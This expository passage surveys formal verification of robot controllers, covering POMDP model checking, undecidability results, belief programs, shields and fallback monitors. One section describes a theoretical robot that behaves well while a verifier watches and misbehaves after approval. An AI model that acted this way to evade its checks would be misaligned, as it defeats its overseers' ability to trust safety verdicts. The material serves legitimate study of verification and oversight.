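This robot is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states by chance alone. Any finite-memory controller turns a finite POMDP into a Markov chain whose states each pair a state of the world with a memory state of the controller. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. The controller picks an action with probability 0.5, the action moves the world to a particular state with probability 0.6, and the controller then keeps its memory state with probability 0.5. The chain makes this combined move with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

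A model with |S| states and a controller with k memory states give a chain with at most |S| × k states. The corridor robot's model has four states: the two corridors, the dock and the stairs. A controller that counts to a lead of three needs seven memory states, one for each lead from −3 to 3, so its chain has at most 28 states.

Each state of the chain has a linear equation that sets its chance of success equal to the weighted average of its successors' chances. The computer first assigns 0 to every state from which the robot cannot reach the target. Without this step, the states of a robot that circles forever would give the equation x = x, which every number satisfies. The remaining equations have exactly one solution, and standard elimination finds it in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of equations.

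Tools such as Storm build the chain automatically, starting from the initial state and adding successors until no new ones appear. Volk and colleagues warn that the user must ensure this process ends. A program with a counter or list that can grow forever has infinitely many states, so their software stops building when the model reaches a set size.

### The difference between finding and checking

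Junges and colleagues show how finding a controller differs from checking one. Suppose the engineer has not yet chosen the probability p that the controller picks the action in their example, or the probability q that it keeps its memory state. The chain then makes the combined move with probability 0.6pq instead of 0.15. A computer can check a controller by putting in numbers for p and q and solving linear equations. To find one, it must also solve for p and q, so the equations contain unknowns multiplied together. With ten observations, four actions and five memory states, there are 950 unknown probabilities like p and q.

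Checking and planning also differ in complexity class. Littman and colleagues proved that checking a small plan with loops is complete for PL, a class inside P, when the robot sees its state and the model lists every state. Finding such a plan under the same conditions is NP-complete.

Checking a controller takes little computation, so some planners use it as a step in finding one. Jansen (2020), in *AI Safety via Formal Verification*, describes the method as guessing a policy and verifying it. But there can be too many guesses to check. With ten observations, four actions and two memory states, there are 8²⁰ deterministic controllers, or about 10¹⁸. At a millisecond per check, trying them all would take about 37 million years. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, use a program in which one part selects a family of controllers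 and another searches it without trying every member. On several models, their method found smaller controllers than existing methods did.

### Claims that no better policy exists

Checking a claim about every policy, such as a claim of optimality, is again undecidable. Any blind robot from the emptiness proof, with its threshold p, can be given one extra action, available only at the start, that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends in failure. A controller that takes this action is optimal exactly if no other plan succeeds with probability greater than p, and no algorithm can decide that for every robot.

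Checking whether a controller is near-optimal is also undecidable when the goal is to reach a target. By the gap theorem, no algorithm can distinguish robots that can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from robots that succeed less than 1% of the time whatever they do. Suppose we give each robot an extra action that succeeds with probability 0.4. A controller that takes this action is 0.6 below the best achievable probability for the first kind of robot and optimal for the second. An algorithm that could check whether a controller is within 0.5 of the best would therefore distinguish the two kinds.

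In many individual cases, a planner can still confirm that a controller is optimal because the planner's upper bound on the best value falls to the controller's value. For discounted rewards, a computer can approximate both values, so it can measure the controller's shortfall to any desired precision. Many safety requirements concern only the controller being checked. For example, solving the linear equations is enough to check whether a robot crashes in fewer than 1% of runs.

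### Surroundings that make choices

A robot's model may include people or other machines whose behavior nobody can describe with fixed probabilities. Engineers then look for the worst case over everything these agents might do. If these agents see the full state, including the robot's memory, the worst case is the value of an ordinary MDP in which they pick the actions, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

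Checking a given robot can become undecidable if the other agent has limited observation. For example, a robot might carry out commands from a remote operator who has no camera. The robot's controller is fixed, and the question is whether any sequence of commands makes it crash with probability greater than p. This is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, with commands as letters and a crash as acceptance. No algorithm can decide it for every robot, or even approximate the worst-case crash probability to within any fixed error below 1/2.

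An algorithm can determine whether one agent with limited observation can reach a target with probability 1, but *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time* (2016) proves that no algorithm can do this for two agents with separate observations. No algorithm can therefore determine whether two operators, each with a partial view, could make a crash certain.

One remedy is to assume that the other agent sees everything. This check is conservative, meaning it never approves an unsafe robot but may reject a safe one. Suppose the robot parks in one of ten bays at random, and a driver who cannot see the bays backs into one of them. The true collision risk is 10%, but an all-seeing driver would hit the robot every time, so the check gives 100%. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) rules out such unrealistic worst cases by letting each component use only what other components have communicated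 to it. This makes the worst case more accurate but brings back the difficulty of limited observation.

Checking that a robot will reach its dock can be easier than checking that it will not crash. Keeping the robot away from its dock forever is a safety objective, with the dock as the bad state. Bertrand and colleagues' algorithm approximates the best achievable chance of meeting any safety objective, so it also approximates the robot's lowest chance of arriving.

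### Programs that act on beliefs

The linear equations also require the controller to have finitely many memory states. A controller that tracks its exact belief may have infinitely many, as the corridor robot does when it keeps looking.

Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, studied this case for belief programs, which are robot programs that can test the robot's own degrees of belief. Belle and Levesque introduced them in 2015. In the main example, a robot on a line believes that it is at position 0 and looks for coffee at position 2. A move east takes it one or two units, with equal probability, and its sensor accurately reports whether there is coffee at its position. The program has the robot either move east or sense, and repeats this choice until the robot is certain that it has reached the coffee.

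Liu and Lakemeyer ask whether the robot becomes certain within two steps with probability at least 0.5. Moving and then sensing achieves exactly 0.5, but the program also allows the robot to sense twice without moving. A property counts as verified only if it holds however the program's open choices are made, so this one fails. The robot is also not guaranteed to ever become certain, because it could keep sensing forever.

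The specification restricts the robot's true position only to 0 or less, so a verifier has to consider infinitely many starting positions. For the two-step question, these positions fall into three groups: 0, −1 and everything further west. If the robot starts at −1, it moves to 0 or 1 and senses no coffee. It then becomes certain that it is at 1, which may be false.

Whether an algorithm can decide such questions depends on the program's actions and on whether the property has a time limit:

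| What may depend on the robot's current state | Time limit in the property | Decidable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely each outcome of an action is | None | No |
| What each outcome does, but not how likely it is | None | No |
| Neither | None | Open |
| Both | A fixed number of steps | Yes |

The first result comes from the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata. The program has one action for each letter of the automaton's alphabet and may choose any of them at each step. The robot's belief about its state then matches the automaton's distribution over states. Its degree of belief that it is in an accepting state never reaches a given threshold, whatever actions the program chooses, if and only if the automaton accepts no word with at least that probability. For the second result, Liu and Lakemeyer use automata whose only random transition is a fair coin toss.

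When the number of steps is fixed, the algorithm sorts the infinitely many possible starting situations into finitely many types and builds a finite POMDP for each type. A tool such as PRISM or Storm can then check these POMDPs one by one.

Even a program with no open choices is hard to check, provided it can compare beliefs exactly. This needs a separate argument, because the undecidability proofs rely on programs that leave choices open. Suppose a robot has one of four hidden faults, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, all equally likely at first. Testing for *a* shuts the robot down half the time if *a* is the true fault, and otherwise does nothing. The odds of *b* against *a* double each time the robot survives this test, and halve each time it survives a test for *b*. The program can therefore use these odds as a counter, which is at zero when *a* and *b* are equally likely. Faults *c* and *d* provide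 a second counter.

Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, a fact Condon and Lipton also used in their proof. Suppose the controller runs such a simulation and drives the robot down the stairs if the simulated program halts. The robot has some chance of surviving any finite number of tests, so it can fall down the stairs if and only if the program halts. So no algorithm can tell, for every controller of this kind, whether the robot is safe.

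Real robots round their beliefs, so their memory is finite and the question is decidable. But ten probabilities stored with 64 bits each have more than 10¹⁹² possible combinations, far too many for a computer to list. An engineer can instead choose and check a controller that rounds much more coarsely or only counts readings.

Even when a proof shows that a robot will come to believe something, the belief may be false. In Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, the coffee robot wrongly believes that its sensor is perfect. When the robot is one unit away from the coffee, the sensor reports coffee 10% of the time. If the robot considers it possible that it has arrived, one such reading makes it certain that it has. The 2025 framework requires the robot's model of its actions and sensors to be correct.

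### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network that acts only on the latest observation is a controller with one memory state. If there are few possible observations, an engineer can run the network on each one, record its outputs in a table and solve the equations as before. Such a table is impossible for camera images, because a color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

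Without a table, even simple questions about a network are NP-hard. A small network can compute "and", "or" and "not", so it can check whether a list of true-or-false values satisfies a 3-SAT problem and output "drive" only if it does. Deciding whether any input makes this network drive means solving the 3-SAT problem. Some networks are therefore hard to check, but whether networks trained for household robots are among them is an empirical question.

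A recurrent network whose memory consists of 100 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible memory values, or about 10⁴⁸¹. Jansen describes a way to reduce this number. Researchers train a recurrent network on sequences of observations and actions, then add a layer that maps its continuous memory to a small, fixed number of memory states. This gives a finite-memory controller, which a model checker can verify on the POMDP. If the controller fails, they look at the decisions that lead to states with a high risk of failure. The network probably needs more training if its choices there are close to random, while the extraction may need more memory states if those choices are consistent.

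The proof then covers the extracted controller, so it applies to the robot only if the robot runs that controller instead of the original network. Jansen reports that the method handles larger examples than other solvers, though its policies are not optimal. The method also requires a POMDP of the task. For a robot that acts on camera images, an engineer would need to specify how likely each image is in each state of a real kitchen, which is much harder than specifying the chance of a wrong reading in the corridor.

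### Compact and continuous models

Even a fixed controller with little memory can be hard to check if the model describes states by their features, because each of the exponentially many states needs its own equation. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) proves that checking a small plan with loops and finding one are both PSPACE-complete for such models. Checking is therefore no easier than finding by this measure.

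This is because a compactly described world can itself be a computer. Suppose the features are the cells of its memory, and the robot's only action carries out one step of computation. A plan that repeats this action forever involves no choices, but checking whether it reaches the goal requires finding out how the computation ends. Simulating it may take too long, because a computer with 100 memory cells can run for 10³⁰ steps before it stops. These results concern the worst case, and a checker may still succeed on a large model if the robot can reach only a small part of it.

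Continuous models have infinitely many states. Suppose a robot can halve or double its distance from a wall with perfect accuracy, and can detect when it is exactly one meter away. Its distance then works as a counter, where doubling adds one, halving subtracts one, and one meter represents zero. Its distance from a second wall can serve as another counter. With two counters, even a controller with a small, finite memory can simulate any program, so checking such controllers is undecidable in general.

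That construction needs perfect accuracy, because noise in the motors and sensors would soon corrupt the counters. Realistic noise therefore plausibly makes many continuous models easier to check, at least approximately, but the argument above does not prove this. In practice, engineers divide the space into cells or approximate the robot's position by a mixture of normal distributions. Both methods introduce errors, which a proof about the robot has to bound.

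### Checks on real robots

Lyons and colleagues compared verification with physical trials in an early project for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their software, VIPARS, combines a robot's mission program with models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. It works out how one cycle of the program changes the robot's position, then applies this change repeatedly to a mixture of normal distributions that represents all the places the robot might be. This avoids listing the states of the combined system.

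In the first mission, two robots took turns advancing through a laboratory toward a bucket that represented a biohazard. One to three trash cans stood in their way, and the software had only their approximate locations. Lyons and colleagues ran the mission 100 times and compared the results with predictions made independently. When the software predicted certain success or certain failure, for either the robots' final distance from their goals or their time, the predicted probability was off by at most about 0.01. The errors were much larger for probabilities in between.

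They also tested two missions, with 50 trials each, in which a single robot used a laser scanner and a map to find its way past a series of waypoints. For one mission with a time limit of 415 seconds, the software predicted an 18% chance of success, but the robot succeeded in 76% of trials. When most runs finish at nearly the same time, a small error in the predicted time causes a large error in the probability of meeting a deadline. Lyons and colleagues suggest that inaccurate calibration caused some of the discrepancies. Another possible cause is that the software kept at most ten normal distributions in each mixture and discarded the rest. The researchers advise operators to avoid deadlines and distance limits in the uncertain range.

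Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, run a model checker on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When the robot detects an obstacle, it uses the latest scan to mark which of 15 states in a simple model are safe and which lead to open space. The checker then tries to verify that no safe path to open space exists. If there is one, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the robot follows it as a plan of two to four steps.

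The small model makes this fast. An earlier system that connected a standard model checker to a driving simulator took about 20 milliseconds to check its model but about three seconds to compile the model and exchange data. Chandler and colleagues' checker took at most 22 milliseconds, within their limit of 100 milliseconds, and used about three kilobytes of memory.

In 45 runs each from inside a cul-de-sac, a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time collided three times and the model checker never did. The model checker also took significantly shorter paths. The collision counts alone are weak evidence, because if both methods had the same risk, the simple controller would have all three collisions about 12% of the time. Forty-five runs without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 6%. In two further pairs of five-minute runs in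 a larger enclosure, the simple controller collided six times and the model checker again had no collisions. The simple controller was trapped in a cul-de-sac for 89 seconds in one run, and spent a total of 79 seconds there over three visits in the other.

Chandler and colleagues also give two informal proofs. The first shows that the robot cannot get stuck in a corner by alternating left and right turns, because no plan contains a left turn directly followed by a right turn, or the reverse, and every plan ends with driving straight. The robot may still get stuck in other ways, such as repeatedly making the same turn between parallel walls.

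The second proof shows that no obstacle comes within a fixed distance of the robot while it drives straight. The robot looks far enough ahead to cover the distance it will travel before the next scan, plus a margin for error. The proof assumes that nothing else moves, that the margin is at least as large as the actual error, and that the robot does not drift sideways between scans, which are about 200 milliseconds apart. In pilot tests, the robot veered strongly to the right when it should have driven straight.

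## Can one procedure verify every robot program?

For most of the properties a regulator would care about, no single tool can check every robot program a manufacturer might submit if the programs may use unlimited memory. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem and does not depend on uncertainty, so it holds even for robots whose motors always work and whose sensors show everything.

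### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that covers almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on how a program responds to its inputs, not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it doubles every number it receives. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and a computer can check it by counting.

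Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a short proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose a checker could recognize every program that doubles numbers. To find out whether some program X halts, we write a new program that first runs X and then returns twice the number it received. If X halts, the new program doubles every number. If X runs forever, the new program never returns anything. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

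This proof does not carry over directly to robots. A robot program repeatedly reads its sensors and acts for as long as the robot is on, rather than taking one input, returning one result and stopping. It has to respond in time on every round. The program in Rice's proof may get stuck running X and never respond, so it is not a working robot program.

### Robots that wait for a program to halt

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, found a construction that does work for robots. Their robots repeat a cycle of sensing and acting, with at most a fixed number of instructions per cycle. An interaction is a sensor reading together with the robot's response, which may be to idle, and a robot's run is an endless stream of interactions. A property is a set of streams, and a robot satisfies the property if every stream it can produce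 belongs to the set. For example, "never drives down the stairs" is the set of all streams without a fall.

The robot in their proof simulates another program X in the background, a few steps per cycle. It always responds on time, even if the simulation goes on forever. What else it does depends on whether a robot that always idles satisfies the property:

- An idle robot never drives down the stairs. To show that this property is undecidable, we build a robot that idles while it simulates X and drives down the stairs if X halts.
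- An idle robot violates the property "returns to its dock again and again". In this case we start with a robot that does keep docking, and have it simulate X on the side and idle forever once X halts.

Either way, the robot violates the property if and only if X halts. An algorithm that could check every robot would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof covers every non-trivial property that meets a condition Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regularity. If a stream violates the property, a period of idling beforehand must not repair it. And if idling forever violates the property, no earlier activity may repair that either. "Never drives down the stairs" is regular, because waiting first does not undo a fall. "Docks at least once" is not, because a robot that docks and then idles forever has satisfied it. (It is undecidable all the same, since a robot can idle until X halts and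 then dock.)

A property with a deadline can be decidable. For example, a computer can check "does not fall in the first 20 cycles" by running the program on every sequence of 20 sensor readings, since the sensors have finitely many possible readings. This property is not regular, because 20 cycles of idling would push any fall past the deadline.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note a stronger result for regular properties. No algorithm can confirm every robot that satisfies such a property, even if the algorithm is allowed to run forever on robots that don't. Falls are easier to confirm, because if a robot can fall, a search will eventually find a sequence of readings that leads to a fall.

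A background program can be hard to check even when it is short and its purpose is clear. Suppose a robot spends its spare time looking for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is a whole number greater than 2, and drives down the stairs if it finds any. The robot is safe because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody could have certified the robot before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

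### Robots that know about the checker

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that no verifier is right about every robot, even if it can watch the robot in action as well as read its program. The verifier chooses situations for the robot, observes its responses, and answers "yes" or "no" after a finite time. The result holds whether or not the verifier is an algorithm.

The robot in this proof can see the verifier's verdict. It behaves well during the test and afterward if the verdict is "no", but misbehaves if the verdict is "yes". Either verdict is therefore wrong. The argument works only if the verifier is consistent, so that a robot that fails one test would fail them all. Otherwise, a "no" could be correct, because another test might have ended in a "yes" and triggered the bad behavior.

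This robot needs hardly any memory, so the result does not depend on simulating programs. The result changes with which of the robot's runs count as possible. A verifier could include runs in which the robot receives either verdict, regardless of which one the verifier actually gives. A robot that would misbehave after a "yes" is then unsafe, and "no" is the correct answer.

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) had already used self-reference against a checker for robots with limited memory. The robots send each other messages, and the checker must decide whether a message is ethical. Suppose a robot can turn left, which is ethical, or right, which is not, and a second robot can advise it to do either. Before giving advice, the second robot's program queries the checker on whether the advice would be ethical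 if it came from a robot with the first robot's program. If the checker returns yes, the second robot recommends turning right. Otherwise it recommends turning left.

When two robots with this program meet, the checker must answer a question about the advice the second robot is about to give, and the robot then does the opposite of whatever the checker answers.

This proof relies on several assumptions:

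- Robots can read each other's programs and internal states.
- In certain listed situations, a robot's advice depends only on its own program and on the other robot's program, state and situation.
- Programmers may combine pieces of programs freely.
- Robots can run or consult the checker without exceeding their own memory.
- The checker must always answer "yes" or "no", and never "I don't know".

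A manufacturer can easily avoid the fourth assumption by checking programs before sale on a large computer that the robots cannot access. The theorem therefore does not rule out a perfect checker for robots with limited memory, as long as the robots cannot consult it. But it does rule out a perfect checker that is a small program every robot carries to check the others.

### A dilemma with a right answer that no algorithm can always find

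In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a dilemma in which the machine has all the facts and one option is clearly right. Most dilemmas that philosophers have designed for machines lack at least one of these features.

No algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a program contains a harmful trap, even though the code determines the answer. For example, suppose an engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch. The software may be harmless, or it may contain a trap that, on a certain date or after a certain series of signals, sends a trolley onto a closed track where people are working. A robot guard has the full source code and must release the engineer to install the software if it is harmless, or keep her in custody if it contains a trap.

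Englert and colleagues prove that the problem remains undecidable even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. Suppose the software counts the signals it has received, simulates a program X for that many steps, and springs the trap if X has halted by then. This software always finishes in time proportional to the number of signals, yet some series of signals springs the trap if and only if X halts.

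As with falls, a search will find a trap if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and an engineer whose program has no trap may stay in custody forever.

Englert and colleagues point out that this is a worst-case result, and that such cases may be rare and artificial. They explain that it is hard to say how rare because there are infinitely many programs, so the share that is hard to check depends on how one encodes and counts them.

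### Real robots have finite memory

The halting problem is undecidable only for programs with unlimited memory, which no robot has. A robot with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ memory states, so a computer can in principle list them all and check what happens in each. If a finite machine can also recognize violations of the property being verified, a computer can decide whether the robot's program satisfies it.

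The number of states can make verification impractical. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits. They suggest keeping systems closer to 2^80 states. Even then, a million computers, each checking a billion states per second, would need 38 years to check them all. Checkers that handle many states at once can do far better on some programs, but not on all.

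Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite memory makes verification possible for only one machine at a time. Suppose a robot simulates X until its memory is full, and drives down the stairs if X halts before then. For any particular amount of memory, a computer can work out whether the robot is safe. But a manufacturer who wants to know whether the robot's program is safe with *any* amount of memory needs to know whether X ever halts, because a program that halts uses only a finite amount. Gumbau Mezquita derives the general form of this objection from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The objection matters for software that will run on many kinds of hardware, but not for someone who sells one robot with a fixed memory.

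Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-rewriting program, whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this does not follow. If a robot chooses a new driving speed every morning, always below a limit that its designers have proved safe, that one proof covers every change even though the robot's behavior never stops changing.

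### Designing robots so that they can be checked

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, which a manufacturer does not have to write. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many different systems this way, all with the property.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. That guarantee alone does not make a system's other properties decidable, although they argue that it does. The railway software in Englert and colleagues' proof halts on every input, and Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots finish every cycle on time, yet checking them is undecidable. Melo and colleagues start with a simple neural network, whose properties are decidable because it halts and its input has a fixed length. If the input has L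 bits, a computer can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

A robot that calls such a network repeatedly and remembers what happened has no fixed limit on its input. Melo and colleagues recognize that such loops can break the guarantee, and suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter rules out endless tasks such as patrolling, unless someone restarts the robot. The restart must also clear the robot's memory, or the separate runs will amount to one long run.

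Their most practical proposal is a filter. A second program checks each of the network's outputs before the robot acts on it, and replaces any it rejects with a safe default, such as stopping. Nobody then has to verify the network itself. If those checks are always correct, the filter never changes the behavior of a robot that was already safe.

An "ethical governor" is a program that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it runs. It only has to judge the robot's next action, not predict everything the robot's program will ever do. The filter shows that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's claim that their theorems rule out such governors is too strong.

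Filters have limits of their own:

- Someone has to write the judge. For "do not enter this area" that may be easy, but for "act ethically" nobody knows how to do it completely.
- The judge needs to know enough about the situation. In the corridor example, a filter that sees only the robot's unreliable readings would have to block every attempt to drive in order to exclude a fall, and the robot would never reach its dock.
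- There has to be a safe default. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a drone in the air cannot simply switch off its motors.
- A filter cannot enforce a goal such as "keep returning to the dock", because no single action violates it. Designers can replace the goal with a deadline, such as docking at least once an hour.

Another approach lets programmers write any program they like, provided they supply a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but a computer can check it mechanically by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. However, some safe programs have no known proof of safety. Before 1994, for example, no manufacturer could have supplied one for the robot that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a robot that has to prove each action safe before taking it must also forgo safe actions whose proofs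 are too long.

Engineers have verified some decision-making programs that they designed to be checked. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how Dennis and colleagues used model checking to obtain guarantees about the plans of an autonomous aircraft that has to make ethical decisions.

### Checks that may reject a safe robot

The undecidability theorems rule out a checker that always answers and is always right. They still allow conservative checks, which may reject a safe program or give no answer but never approve an unsafe one. For the railway software, a computer could scan the code and approve the program only if it contains no instruction that could set the switch toward the closed track. This check will reject some harmless programs, such as one that contains the instruction but never executes it.

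Every conservative checker fails to approve infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding those to a list of approved programs would produce a checker that confirms every safe program, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's stronger result rules out. Any conservative checker can still be improved to approve more safe programs.

This may be less of a limitation than it seems, because a programmer can often rewrite a rejected program so that the checker accepts it. In the railway example, deleting the unused instruction is enough. The theorems don't establish how often such a rewrite is possible or how much work it takes, which depends on the programs people write in practice.

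How much it matters that a program can't be verified also depends on who is affected. The guard's dilemma is harsh because Englert and colleagues make the engineer's freedom depend on her software. A real guard could release her without installing it. Similarly, a regulator can usually reject a robot that nobody can verify, and the manufacturer loses only a sale.

In the military version of the dilemma, rejecting a program can do harm. Terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving convoys to make them crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their programs, and must use deadly force if and only if a program is malicious. A drone that attacks whenever it cannot prove a program harmless will kill innocent passengers, but attacking only when it can prove malice will allow some terrorist attacks.

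### What authors conclude for design and policy

Englert and colleagues conclude that their result is a strong argument for banning lethal autonomous weapons. They worry that governments will misuse the mathematics to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" malfunction. For AI systems in general, they recommend requiring manufacturers to obtain official approval for each type of machine and to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also recommend that each machine have a registered custodian and keep a log that nobody can alter.

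The undecidability result only weakly supports a ban, because it applies equally to the software in elevators and washing machines. Treating weapons differently has to be justified on other grounds, such as the harm they can do and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, which Englert and colleagues also discuss. Their demand for proofs fits the theorem better, because it puts the burden on the manufacturer, who can choose a design that can be verified.

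Most of the others also recommend restricting the design. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call for methods that make systems correct by construction, and Melo and colleagues want guarantees to come from a system's architecture rather than from checks on a finished model. In their 2021 report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann propose limiting the programs that robots may run. They also suggest that laws for robots should leave no room for differing opinions, for example by always giving priority to a vehicle's passengers. Clear rules would make violations easier to define, but predicting whether a robot will break them would remain a problem.

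Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) apply the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI in general, arguing in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The halting problem alone does not show this. A computer that can run any program may be running one that is easy to predict, so whether a powerful AI model is predictable depends on the model.

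*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an AI agent may take before a human has to step in. Existing rules often depend on how much computation went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami argues that this misses agents whose abilities come mainly from computation done while running. Under the proposal, developers would give a regulator a list of the actions an agent may take, the maximum number it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

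Undecidability has only a small role in Osogami's argument. It appears in an appendix on planning without observations, which cites the theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a good enough plan exists. Osogami mainly argues that nobody can observe the full state of the world, so rules that depend on recognizing dangerous states are impractical, and regulators should look at the sequence of actions instead. Limiting the number of steps makes many undecidable questions decidable, but Osogami relies on experience with shorter sequences, not on calculation.

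The simplest version of the rule would allow sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. No trial can cover every sequence, since an agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ sequences of length 20. The rule also depends on one more step adding little risk, but a robot that moves toward a staircase one centimeter at a time may be safe for 99 steps and fall on the hundredth.

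Osogami acknowledges that the assumption needs empirical support and will not hold for every set of actions. The proposal also does not yet handle separate agents whose actions combine by chance. It would slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

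## What assurance is left when a full proof is out of reach?

When nobody can prove that a robot's whole program is safe, engineers can block its dangerous actions, add a simple fallback controller, or test the robot many times. Blocking and fallback rely on proofs about something much simpler than the planner. Testing needs no model of the robot, but it supports only statistical claims.

### Shields

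A shield is a filter of the kind described in the previous section. It blocks any action after which staying safe could no longer be ensured. It has to look more than one step ahead, because a robot may enter a place where nothing has gone wrong yet but every way out is dangerous.

For a POMDP, a computer can build a shield from belief supports, the sets of states the robot might be in. It first lists the supports from which some policy stays safe with certainty, using the crossing-out method described earlier for safety objectives. The shield then allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to a support on the list.

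*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives an example on a six-by-six grid. Each move takes the robot one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot starts in the first cell of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. After one move east, it may be in the second or third cell. Another move east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth. If the sensors reveal nothing, the risk of a collision is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, but the shield blocks the second move because it blocks any action with a nonzero risk.

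A shield that only prevents accidents may eventually block every action and leave the robot stuck. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, therefore list only supports from which the robot can stay safe and reach its target with probability 1. Any policy that obeys such a shield is safe, and if it keeps trying every allowed action, it eventually reaches the target, though there is no limit on how long this may take.

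Like other methods based on supports, a shield depends only on which transitions and readings are possible in the model, not on their probabilities. If the goal is just to avoid bad states, it is safe for the model to include transitions that never happen, because they can only make the shield stricter. But if the model omits a transition that can happen, the shield may allow a fatal action.

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six simulated grid worlds with robots that learn by trial and error. Over 5,000 runs, robots without a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average while learning and 1,023 times afterward, and robots with a shield never broke them. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly partway through training, the averages were 1,867 and 502. When they phased it out, the averages were 27 and 5, so the robots had learned mostly but not perfectly safe habits.

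Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP, the online planner that represents a belief by sampled states. On their largest refueling problem, the planner entered unsafe states 192 times per run on average without a shield, and never with one. Computing a single shield for that model took longer than their one-hour limit, so they split the model into smaller parts, such as separate rooms, and computed a shield for each. This worked for models with up to 1.2 million states. Shields raised the average score on the refueling problem from −199 to 934 when applied in the better way, but lowered it on the largest model from 1,008 to 540.

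Like POMCP, the shield can miss rare dangers, because it may approve a dangerous action if the sample omits a possible state. Tracking the exact set of possible states (the support) avoids this problem.

Carr and colleagues computed a shield for a model with 270 states in six seconds, even though such a model has about 10⁸¹ possible supports. They used the method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which looks for a large set of safe supports instead of all of them. The resulting shield is conservative and may block some safe actions.

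Ignoring probabilities can also make a shield useless. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tried a support-based shield on a model of an aircraft that follows a runway's center line using a camera. The camera's errors left so many positions possible that no support was safe, and the shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

### Fallback controllers

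Another approach leaves the main controller unverified and adds a monitor and a simple, verified fallback controller, which might only brake. The monitor switches to the fallback when the main controller is about to bring the robot too close to danger. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the proof, which covers only the monitor and the fallback.

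A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, keeps the robot safe from then on. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable. For a robot that approaches a staircase at speed v, is a distance d away and can brake at a rate a, the condition is

v² ≤ 2ad.

At 1 meter per second, with braking of 0.5 m/s², the robot needs one meter to stop.

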